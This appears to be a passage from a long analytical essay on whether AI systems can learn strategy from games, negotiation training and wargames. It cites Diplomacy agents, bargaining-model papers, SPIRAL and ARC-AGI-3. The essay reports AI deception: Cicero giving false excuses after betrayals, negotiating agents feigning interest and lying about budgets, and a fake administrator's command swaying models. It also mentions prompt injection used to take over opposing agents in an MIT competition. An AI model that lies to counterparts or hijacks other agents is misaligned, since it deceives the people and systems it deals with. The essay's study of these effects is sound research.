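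When Cicero was about to betray an ally, any honest message about its plans might lower its expected score, so its filters rejected them all and it went silent. On the next turn, it often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it picked up this excuse from human players, and reports that it worked well unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same person. The intents covered planned moves, not explanations of past ones, so they did little to prevent false excuses. Zijlstra's account is one insider's recollection, not a controlled comparison, but it shows how a system built to be honest about its plans can still mislead people.

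### Diplomacy with general language models

Language models are trained on text about diplomacy and war before they play any games, so they may need fewer games to learn Diplomacy. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to play the no-press game. The model writes orders for one unit at a time, taking into account those it has already written, instead of choosing among all combinations at once. Against six copies of DipNet, writing orders this way raised the model's score from 0.2% to 9.9% before any training on Diplomacy games. Training on those games raised it further, to 29.4%. With the same training, a model that chose all its orders at once scored 0.8%.

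In a mixed population of agents, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero's no-press play averaged 20.8% when neither used search to choose moves. Xu and colleagues say that DipLLM used 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, but they estimated Cicero's data from the number of processors it used. Much of what DipLLM learned also came from other systems. DipNet, which had been trained to imitate people, played the training games, and a planner scored the possible orders with a value function already trained by reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues showed that a language model can learn good strategy from relatively few games once another system has worked out which moves are good, but not that it can work this out itself from the final results of a few games.

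For *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues built software that lets any language model play the full game without special training. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, although the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of orders as invalid. The tests included no human players, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results can't show how today's models would fare against people.

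The small models often ordered their units to stay put, so Duffy and colleagues wrote prompts that urged them to attack. Devstral-Small's wins as France then rose from three in ten games to nine in ten. Much of its earlier weakness therefore came from passive play, which one piece of general advice could correct, rather than from an inability to plan. But the researchers had to notice the passive play first, and the advice might work less well against opponents who punish reckless attacks.

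Conversation could also change the models' relative strength. OpenAI's o3 clearly outscored Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, when neither could talk, but its lead almost vanished in the full game. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. If so, skill at making friends can hinder a player who doesn't also know when to give up a friendship.

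Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion by having a model playing Turkey try to win over six hostile powers, all played by the small model Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command worked about as often as the best of these tactics, but shifted allegiances more than twice as far. Human players wouldn't take such a command seriously, but a system rewarded for beating these opponents could learn to rely on it. Training a system against other language models instead of copies of itself therefore wouldn't necessarily prepare it to deal with people.

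### How much did success depend on human data?

The agents that did well among people all used human games, but for different purposes. Cicero needed them in order to talk like a player and predict what people would do after a conversation. Diplodocus needed them in order to coordinate without words, while self-play taught it strategies that experienced players avoided. BRBot's 23% suggests that practice against a good imitation of people can provide much of the benefit. Diplomacy is therefore evidence against the strongest form of premise 4, that training in an artificial environment can never improve strategic decisions against real people.

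It is much weaker evidence about markets and wars. To match Cicero's data, the coffee-machine firm would need records of more than 100,000 market entries, including every firm's decisions and many of the private messages between firms. Pre-training on text may partly replace such records, since DipLLM's base model reached 9.9% with no Diplomacy training once it could choose orders one unit at a time. A language model might therefore give the firm a rough *τ*, a guess at how rivals and retailers usually respond. The firm would still need *Q*, the value of each possible decision. In Diplomacy, *Q* came from a simulator that applied the rules exactly and could replay the game as often as training required.

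## Can negotiation be trained from measured outcomes?

Calculating what an agreement is worth in an ordinary sale takes one subtraction, whereas estimating it in Diplomacy took an exact simulator and a value function trained on many games. So if training by reward can teach any of the skills that strategists use on other people, it should be able to teach haggling.

### How to score a negotiation

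Suppose a café is selling a used coffee machine. The owner will accept no less than 60 and a customer will pay no more than 100. These limits are their reservation values, and neither side knows the other's. The surplus is the gap between them, 40. If they settle on 75, the seller gains 15 and the buyer gains 25. In general, with a seller's minimum *s*, a buyer's maximum *b* and a price *p*, the seller's share of the surplus is

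(*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*)

which here is 15/40, or 37.5%. The buyer gets the rest. If they fail to agree, both gain nothing.

Haggling over the price only divides the surplus of 40, but the two sides can increase it by trading things they value differently. If early delivery would cost the seller 5 and be worth 15 to the buyer, including it raises the surplus to 50. At a price of 85, the seller then gains 20 and the buyer 30, each 5 more than before. If the seller's minimum is higher than the buyer's maximum, there is no surplus and both should walk away.

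A simulated negotiation takes minutes, and developers can repeat it at will. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, used 13,312 negotiations in a training run of 104 steps, with 128 per step. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, had a model attempt each sale eight times with the same item and limits. Developers can compare these attempts, which they can't do with a market entry. Real haggling is also plentiful. Bergemann and colleagues cite research on more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which patient buyers got lower prices and experienced traders captured more of the surplus.

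### Deal or No Deal

The first language systems trained from negotiation outcomes learned to bargain much better with each other than with people. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) collected 5,808 short text conversations in which paid participants negotiated how to divide some books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and scored zero if the pair failed to agree. A neural network trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

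Lewis and colleagues then tried two improvements. They trained the agent with reinforcement learning by having it bargain with a fixed copy of the imitation model, using its own points as the reward. They also had the agent plan each message by drafting ten candidates, simulating five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sending the candidate with the best average result.

Lewis and colleagues kept the practice partner fixed because, when both sides learned, the messages drifted away from human language. The points don't depend on whether anyone else could understand the conversation, so two learners aren't rewarded for sticking to ordinary English. To limit the drift further, they trained the model to imitate human conversations again after every four reinforcement-learning updates. DORA had a similar problem in Diplomacy, where its copies seem to have settled on conventions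 that outsiders didn't share.

| Agent | Average score against the imitation model | Average score against people | Share of conversations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The agent with both improvements outscored its human partners by 4.6 to 4.2. But the plain imitator had scored 4.7 while its partners got 5.8, so bargaining harder mostly reduced what the other side got. The tougher agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked on the imitation model, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The agents also learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could "concede" it later.

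### Tests of models and prompts

Once general language models could hold a conversation, researchers began testing them as negotiators without training them for the task. Bergemann and colleagues summarise several tests from 2024, all on models that are now long out of date. In NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games, models followed similar patterns whatever the context. In other tests, they accepted offers that were clearly worse than the alternatives, and in games with several parties they behaved inconsistently from one encounter to the next.

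*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, run from MIT, to compare negotiation prompts. The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, all wrote prompts for the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. The resulting agents played about 120,000 negotiations against one another, over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. Agents with warmer prompts reached agreement more often but claimed less value in the deals they made, while dominant agents claimed more. Some entrants used prompt injection, slipping instructions into a message to take control of the other agent. This can win a scored negotiation between machines without any bargaining skill.

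Entrants could test their prompts in practice negotiations and revise them, so the competition shows people learning from measured outcomes, although the model itself did not learn. Scores can also identify which models negotiate well. When Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 captured the most surplus both as buyer and as seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost but conceded quickly and still closed 95.6% of possible deals.

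### Training on the result of the deal

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a medium-sized model as a buyer of 802 real products. The seller was another copy of the original model, which the software prevented from selling below cost. The buyer's reward for a deal was

*R* = (*b* − *p*) / |*b* − *s*|

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Walking away earned 0, and offering more than its budget earned −1. In the café example, paying 75 would earn 25/40, or 0.625.

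The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, but then bargained too aggressively and closed fewer deals. After that it raised its opening offers slightly, and later lowered them again while still closing about 90% of possible deals. On one product with a budget of $56, the untrained model paid the whole budget, while the trained one opened at $10 and paid $30. Liu and colleagues attribute the late improvement to persuasive language, but the conversations also grew longer, so persistence may have contributed as much.

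On products it hadn't seen, the buyer's average reward was 0.766, compared with 0.013 before training and 0.402 for GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model. Liu and colleagues then replaced the seller with GPT-5.4, which the buyer had never faced. The trained buyer's reward fell to 0.408, but GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer also fell, to 0.182, so the drop mostly reflects a tougher seller. Because the trained buyer was aggressive, it closed only 75.0% of deals, compared with 91.4% for GPT-5.4.

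Training on outcomes can also teach the wrong lesson if the reward is badly designed. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small models to imitate a stronger model's negotiations, then used reinforcement learning. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 97.3% of possible deals before training, 49.3% after imitation and 99.0% after reinforcement learning. Its share of the surplus rose after imitation, then fell after reinforcement learning to 40.2%, almost where it began. Bergemann and colleagues think reinforcement learning eroded a useful selectivity. But closing more deals was the right choice for this seller under the scoring used. If half of its deals had failed, it would have needed about 81% of the surplus in the rest to earn as much, and sellers got at most 68% after imitation.

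The damage is clearer in sales where no good deal was possible. Walking away and accepting a loss both earned a reward of zero, so training did not teach the models to refuse bad deals. When selling to o3-mini, the smaller model made a deal in only 0.25% of these sales after imitation, but in 6.5% after reinforcement learning, which was more than before any training. Liu and colleagues avoided this by penalising losses, so the problem comes from the reward and is easy to fix.

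Tabacof and Joglekar, who work for a company that sells customer-service AI, trained models of four sizes to act as sellers negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. In their main comparison, gains ranged from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest, on a scale from −0.3 to 1. For the two largest models, about nine-tenths of the seller's gain came out of the buyer's share, and the joint gain barely changed. Training with larger updates raised the joint gain, so the method can teach a model to increase the joint gain as well as to claim more of it. The improvement transferred less well to used-car sales, which were left out of training. Only two of the eight trained models clearly improved there.

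All three experiments tested their trained models against other language models, which may share weaknesses that people don't have. In the most aggressive of Tabacof and Joglekar's training runs, most of the gain came against a buyer from the same family of models as the practice opponents. Gains against models may shrink against people, as they did in *Deal or No Deal?*, where the agents' large gains against a machine mostly disappeared.

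### Agents that buy and sell for people

If agents increasingly trade with other agents, skill at negotiating against machines will be valuable in itself. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which agents trade on behalf of customers and businesses. Tabacof and Joglekar cite it for the finding that buyers based on language models favour the first proposal they receive. Their largest seller learned to name terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26.0%, which may exploit this preference. A seller that relied on that preference would do worse once buyers learned to compare offers.

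In December 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let agents trade its employees' belongings in *Project Deal*. Each participant's agent had $100 to spend. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* reports that Claude asked participants for their minimum prices in interviews beforehand. A developer could use such answers to compute a reward from real sales, though a seller's stated minimum may be only a guess.

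Anthropic ran four versions of its Project Deal market with different models. The e-commerce news site Shopifreaks reports in *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026) that people with stronger models got objectively better results, but those who did worse didn't seem to notice. If that is typical, customer satisfaction would be a poor substitute for a measured outcome, because a customer can be happy with a bad deal.

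### What the score leaves out

Liu and colleagues' trained buyer settled at $30 after telling the seller that it could go no higher, although its budget was $56. The lie did the buyer no harm because the two would never meet again. But a coffee-machine maker that bluffs a supermarket chain may face the same purchasing manager next year. Developers could make the agents meet repeatedly and remember each other, but the full harm from a lie might then appear only after many deals, which would lengthen the horizon again.

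Vaccaro and colleagues measured something closer to reputation by having each agent rate its counterpart after the conversation. These ratings correlated moderately with people's ratings (0.54, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). They are available as soon as the conversation ends, so developers could add them to a reward. But this could raise the Goodhart problem again, because a system trained on the ratings might learn to leave a good impression without being a reliable partner.

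A score computed on the day of signing also treats every promise as already kept. A supplier that signs in May and promises delivery in October gets full credit in May. The game Diplomacy comes closer to testing promises, because its agreements don't bind players' later moves. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found that human winners used tactics such as reasoning and building rapport more than human losers did throughout the game. This is a correlation, and it may arise because other players are more willing to talk to someone who is winning.

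The training experiments also involve only two parties and a single conversation. Suppose the coffee-machine maker wants four retailers to drop the incumbent's exclusive contracts. Each will agree only if it expects the others to, and the incumbent can win a retailer back with a discount. Such a coalition might take months to form and fall apart a year later. Developers could measure the result, but they would have to simulate how the four retailers and the incumbent react, with few real cases to check the simulation against.

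### Is good bargaining the same as good strategy?

Every scored negotiation gives the agent its reservation value, but a strategist can change that value before the negotiation starts. If the café owner finds a second customer who will pay 80, her minimum rises from 60 to 80, and she does better than the original price of 75 even if she haggles badly. Likewise, how much the coffee-machine maker must concede to a supermarket chain depends on whether it has already built an online shop, and whether it should be in that market at all. These earlier choices usually matter more than the last few points of surplus.

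Bargaining is therefore one component of strategy, and its results are unusually easy to check. Training on deal outcomes refutes premise 3 if the premise is meant to cover all dealings with people who respond, because feedback on a price negotiation is fast, exact and easy to collect. It does not refute the premise for the decisions that determine what there is to negotiate about.

Laidlaw and colleagues' work on the effective horizon suggests that good bargaining could still make it easier to learn which markets to enter, because a firm's results would then be better evidence of whether it had chosen the right market. But the firm would get only one result for each market it entered.

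## Does skill learned in games transfer to other problems?

Real markets give the coffee-machine firm so few results to learn from that it would help if an AI system could practise on games, where feedback is plentiful, and then apply the skill to markets. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, can't transfer its skill to other kinds of task because it can only output Stratego moves. A language model can read both a poker hand and an algebra problem as text, so researchers can train it on one and test it on the other.

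Playing games might make a language model better at other games, at mathematics and reasoning tests, or at open-ended planning, which has no fixed list of moves or scoring rule. Transfer to open-ended planning would most weaken Premise 4, that no artificial environment is an adequate substitute for real feedback on strategy. Researchers have mostly measured transfer to other games and to tests, which are much easier to grade.

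### Training a language model on three small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models through self-play on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (which has a three-card deck and one round of betting), and Simple Negotiation, in which players trade resources such as wood and gold that they value differently. All three games are zero-sum, so even the negotiation ends in a draw or a win for one player, and the players earn nothing extra for a deal that benefits both.

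One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. As in the Generals.io training, the only reward is the final result, but here that reward trains the written reasoning as well as the moves.

The two seats aren't equal, because whoever starts tic-tac-toe has an advantage. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average reward *b* for each seat in each game. After a game with reward *R*, it calculates

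*b* ← 0.95*b* + 0.05*R*  and  *A* = *R* − *b*

and uses *A* as the advantage. If *b* is about 0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second, a win earns the first player about 0.6 and the second about 1.4. Without separate averages, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and two tests of science and general knowledge. After 400 training steps, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. A larger Qwen model gained 10.1 points and Octothinker-8B-Base gained 8.0. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, gained only 2.0, and a model already trained extensively in reasoning gained 1.4.

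One experiment compared self-play with imitation of 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. Imitation raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 39.7%, a gain about half as large as that from self-play. Self-play did better on average for all five models, but the imitated games were played by language models, so the result doesn't show that self-play teaches more than the games of strong human players would.

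Training against fixed opponents also worked less well. With Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite as the opponent, the model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues think it learned to exploit one opponent's habits. In self-play its win rate against its own recent versions stayed near 50%, as it should when both sides improve together. (It would also stay there if neither improved, so the evidence for learning has to come from the outside tests.)

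Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 9.4 points to 43.4%, compared with a gain of 10.5 points from training on all three games. Kuhn poker has only three cards, so it can hardly teach long-range planning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits, such as working through cases one at a time, which appeared in 72% of its games late in training and 71% of its mathematics solutions. But this overlap doesn't show that the model learned the habit from the games.

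### Gains from rewards that contain no information

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems using randomly assigned rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), this raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that this family of models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers or only for an answer's format.

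Random rewards push as often in one direction as in the other, so their effects should cancel. One explanation for the gains is that training methods cap how far a single update can change an answer's probability, which keeps the effects from cancelling completely. The cap may favour the model's existing tendencies, such as reasoning in something like program code. Another explanation is that the model had memorised the test. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third is that random rewards can help any sufficiently strong model, since some later experiments found gains outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

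*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an experiment in which OLMo-2, a model from another family, received rewards decided by coin toss for its responses to random strings of text. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Neither the input nor the reward contained any mathematics to learn, so such training may make an ability the model already has easier to use.

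A rise in test scores after game training is therefore weak evidence that the games taught anything. A convincing experiment needs at least these controls:

- **Equal training on ordinary problems.** If that raises scores just as much, the games contributed nothing special.
- **Models from other families.** Random rewards did little for Llama in the original experiments, and sometimes harmed it.
- **A check on formatting.** A model may know the answer but put it where the grading program doesn't look.

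Formatting can greatly affect a model's test score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B performed much worse with its official chat template, the standard text wrapped around a user's question. Much of the model's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only recovered the score it had without the template. Graders also differ in how strictly they treat format. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes one that searches the text for a letter if a multiple-choice answer isn't in the expected form. A stricter grader would mark the same answer wrong.

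Liu and colleagues argue that uninformative rewards can't explain SPIRAL's gains, because the model collapsed when it trained against an opponent that moved at random. But a player can still earn rewards against a random opponent by playing well, so this doesn't test random rewards. A closer control would use ordinary self-play and toss a coin to decide which side gets the point.

### How much do the games add?

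*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete controls. To get far more games than people had written by hand, it uses a language model to write each new game inside a template that fixes how rewards and hidden information work. A model from a different family programs the same game from its description alone, and the software rejects the game if the two versions ever differ on an outcome. This produced 26 new games in addition to SPIRAL's three.

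Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. For comparison, a second group of copies imitated Qwen3-32B on ordinary reasoning problems, using the same amount of text. A third group trained only on SPIRAL's games, and a fourth on the new games with all the reasoning removed. The table gives average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning.

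| Model | Before | Moves without reasoning | Ordinary problems | SPIRAL's games | GameSmith's games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |

Training on games raised one model's score from 45.5 to 62.5, but training on ordinary problems raised it to 60.8, only 1.7 points less. Compared with ordinary problems, games gave two other models about three points more and Mistral-Nemo 5.8 points less. Most of the improvement probably came from imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, regardless of its subject. Self-play after this imitation stage added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

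The mathematics scores are better evidence that training on games helps with other problems. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7 on mathematics after imitating games and 40.6 after imitating ordinary problems, even though 43% of the ordinary problems were competition mathematics. The larger Qwen model and GLM-4-9B showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new betting and negotiation games require players to add up hands and inventories, so the models may have been practising arithmetic.

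Removing the reasoning made every model much worse, so learning to put an answer in the right place isn't enough to produce the gains. This result doesn't show how much formatting contributed to them, though, because these models had also learned to answer without thinking.

In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct way of teaching a language model to look ahead. They trained search programs by self-play on four board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. Software turned each program's analysis of a position into text that gave the best move, a plausible alternative and sometimes the opponent's reply. The language model then practised on the same positions, and training made its word choices more like those of a frozen copy that could see the analysis. As a control, they replaced the search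 programs with a bot that followed simple fixed rules.

| Model | Maths: before | Maths: rule bot | Maths: search | New games won: before | New games won: rule bot | New games won: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 53.7% | 55.8% | 62.7% |
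| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 12.5 points in mathematics after learning from search and 9.8 after learning from the rule bot, which did no searching. For the other models, the two gains in mathematics were almost the same. In games that the models hadn't trained on, learning from search raised win rates by seven to ten points more than learning from the rule bot did, except for Llama. So looking ahead may carry over to other games without doing much for mathematics. But most of these win rates come in steps of five points, which suggests that each is based on only about 20 games.

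SPIRAL's original result also looks less secure after Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) re-ran its published code for *STRATAGEM*. Qwen3-4B-Base gained an average of 4.4 points on the same eight tests, instead of 10.5. Their own method raised the model's average by 10.3 points to 43.3%, slightly below the score Liu and colleagues reported for SPIRAL. The two teams tested their models differently. Some of the test sets are also very small. On one competition, Feng and colleagues report that accuracy doubled from 10% to 20%, which means the model solved six of 30 problems instead of three.

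STRATAGEM changes the reward as well. It multiplies the advantage from each game by a score for how abstract and reusable the reasoning is, and adds a bonus if the reasoning develops over the game. GPT-4 assigns both scores. Two other models and a panel of people broadly agreed with its scores. However, the reward no longer depends only on ground truth, and a model could learn to make its reasoning merely sound abstract.

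### New ability, or more reliable use of an old one?

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied a different kind of self-play, in which a model sets itself programming problems and then solves them. They compared models before and after this training by giving them many attempts at each test problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

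1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem on one attempt from 2% to 30%. Given 200 attempts, the untrained model would still solve it at least once 98% of the time, almost as often as the trained one. Chae and colleagues found this pattern with self-play, which helped when models had few attempts. With many attempts, the untrained models did as well or slightly better. The trained models' answers also became less varied. The researchers conclude that self-play made existing abilities more reliable, but that the original model's capacity still limited what it could do.

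This limit matters less than it seems for long plans. Errors compound over many steps, so a model that becomes more reliable at each step may complete plans that it almost never completed before, even if it could already do each step. Reliability also matters because a firm entering a market can't make 200 attempts and keep the best. The harder problem for strategy is that the model may get a step wrong because it misunderstands a rival, which more consistent reasoning won't fix.

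### Playing unfamiliar games

SPIRAL's models also improved at games outside their training. After self-play on the three training games, Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from 7.8% to 31.6% in Snake, from 0.2% to 99.8% in Pig Dice (in which players decide when to stop rolling), and from 49.6% to 84.0% in Truth and Deception.

However, the untrained model was so weak that it won less often at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a program that chose its moves at random. The ordinary instruction-following version of the same model averaged 66.1% on the three new games, compared with 71.8% for the SPIRAL model. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to follow instructions and make legal moves. STRATAGEM did better than SPIRAL on the same new games, but each comparison used only ten matches.

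General models now provide much stronger evidence. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made up of small visual games without instructions. A player must work out the goal and how the game works by acting, then plan an efficient solution. The score compares the player's number of actions with that of people playing for the first time, penalises extra actions steeply and gives later levels more weight (*Schema*, 2026). People can solve all the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

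Scores since then depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes between a Standard harness and a Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's latest flagship model scores 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

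Only the Standard scores allow a like-for-like comparison between models, and on that measure GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared the 7.8% with the 99.9% instead. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher score is the relevant one for judging what a complete system can do. The higher score also suggests that some failures at long tasks come from losing track of earlier reasoning, which would hurt a strategist who has to revise a plan months later.

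ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Such a system may need far fewer episodes than Ataraxos did to learn something new, which weakens any argument based on needing millions of them. However, these scores don't show which part of a model's training produced the skill, and OpenAI could have trained it on similar puzzles. Players can also discover the games' rules by experimenting and restarting, whereas a firm that cuts its price to see how a rival responds can't start over.

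### From games to open-ended planning

People have long hoped that skill learned in games would transfer to other problems. In 2016, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined studies on teaching children chess and found an average benefit of about a third of a standard deviation on academic and cognitive tests. But hardly any of the studies compared chess with another new activity, so the benefit could have come from extra attention or the excitement of doing something different.

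Sala and Gobet then ran two experiments with that control. In the larger one, some of the 233 children had 25 hours of chess lessons, while others learned draughts or had no extra lessons. The groups showed no significant difference in mathematical problem-solving afterwards. Sala and Gobet argue that chess skill depends largely on patterns specific to chess, which don't help with mathematics.

Language models may transfer skills that people don't, and they can practise far more than 25 hours' worth of games. But research on them could easily repeat the mistake of the chess research on children, which was to compare game training with no training at all. GameSmith compared game training with training on ordinary problems, which is closer to comparing chess with draughts. Most of the apparent benefit disappeared in both comparisons.

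The evidence supports transfer to other simple games and, for some models, modest transfer to mathematics and reasoning tests. None of the training experiments tested open-ended planning. Liu and colleagues say it is an open question whether SPIRAL's approach would work in more complex, open-ended environments such as Minecraft and realistic robot simulations. A direct test would train two copies of a model equally, one on games and one on ordinary problems, and then have both plan against unfamiliar opponents in a contest with no predefined list of moves.

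Game training could still give a planner useful habits. Late in SPIRAL's training, the model calculated expected values in 78% of its games, and a company director deciding whether to enter a market should calculate them too. But in Kuhn poker the rules set the payoffs and the three-card deck limits what the opponent can hold, while the director has to work out how competitors might respond, how likely each response is and what it would cost.

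## Can wargames teach strategy to people or machines?

Before entering a market, the coffee-machine firm could ask half of its managers to play the rival and see how they respond to a price cut. Armies have rehearsed this way for two centuries with wargames, in which people play the commanders or governments in an invented conflict. Many wargames let players attempt anything they can describe, so these games involve the open-ended planning that card and board games lack. No rulebook covers every such move, so somebody has to decide what an unexpected move achieves. Determining what happens after the moves is called adjudication, and it can be done by an umpire, a rule or a model.

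### How a turn works

Suppose two teams are fighting over a port. A typical turn has four steps.

1. The organisers tell each team what its scouts and diplomats would know.
2. Each team confers in private, then writes its orders and often its reasons.
3. The adjudicator compares the orders and decides what happened.
4. The organisers update the map, and the next turn begins.

If a machine learned from this game, step 3 would be its reward function. If the adjudicator decided that a landing failed, training would make the machine less likely to attempt landings, even if a real one would have succeeded. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites the wargame analyst Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls the adjudicator the dominant player because whoever decides the outcome of each move controls the reality that everyone else sees.

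In the 1820s, the wargame Kriegsspiel used tables and dice to decide outcomes. By the 1870s, many umpires had switched to their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Today's handbooks call these methods rigid and free adjudication. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules give a result that the umpire may change.

Epstein compared the methods in an exercise where players state an action's chance of success and list its pros and cons. Under the rigid rule, a player who claims a chance of *c* per cent must reach the target

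*D* = (100 − *c*)/5 + 1

with the roll of a 20-sided die plus a modifier. The modifier is mainly the number of pros minus the number of cons, up to 3 either way. In one case, a player claimed 60%, so the target was 9. The roll was 10 and the modifier 2, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the same action freely, it set a target of 12 with no modifier, and the same roll failed.

Epstein had language models judge 378 actions again, all from nine scripted games of a single exercise, with the dice rolls held fixed. When the same model judged the actions twice, 3% to 6% of outcomes changed if it started from the rule, and 14% to 16% changed if it judged freely. These changes barely affected the totals. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rule's decisions, but successes rose only from 271 to 279. Epstein measured how consistent the rulings were and did not test whether they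 were correct.

The rigid rule gives consistent rulings, but a system trained on them could easily exploit it. A player who claims 60% and has a modifier of 2 succeeds 70% of the time. If the same player claimed 95% and listed three more pros than cons, they would fail only on a roll of 1, even with the same plan. Free judges followed players' claims much less closely, so inflated claims would work less well on them, but a system might learn to write arguments that they like.

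### Games for teaching and games for analysis

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) distinguishes wargames that educate players from wargames that answer a question. A teaching game can use a crude combat rule and still give officers useful practice at making decisions with incomplete information. The same rule could ruin an analytical game about whether a fleet can defend Taiwan.

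Even analysts often care less about who wins than about how players reach their decisions. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that good designers treat a game as an expensive, one-off research project whose ending may matter less than what happens along the way. Training an AI system on wins and losses would discard most of that information. It would also require results as accurate as an analytical game's and far more games than human teams could play.

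### Do wargames make people better strategists?

The best-known success story is the US Naval War College, whose students played more than 300 wargames between the world wars, many of them simulating a war with Japan. An officer could lose several of these simulated wars and discuss each defeat with his opponents. Admiral Chester Nimitz, a former student who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said that the games had covered the war so thoroughly that only the kamikaze attacks surprised him. Historians also credit the games with helping to persuade planners to replace a quick dash across the Pacific with a slower advance from base to base.

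Nimitz was exaggerating. Japan surprised the navy several times, including off Savo Island in August 1942, when its cruisers sank four Allied heavy cruisers in a night battle without losing a ship. His testimony also can't separate the effect of the games from the effects of exercises at sea and America's much larger industry, and the navy had no comparable group of admirals who had never played. The games plausibly taught officers about distance, supply and the order in which to seize bases, but nobody can say how much they improved the officers' strategic decisions.

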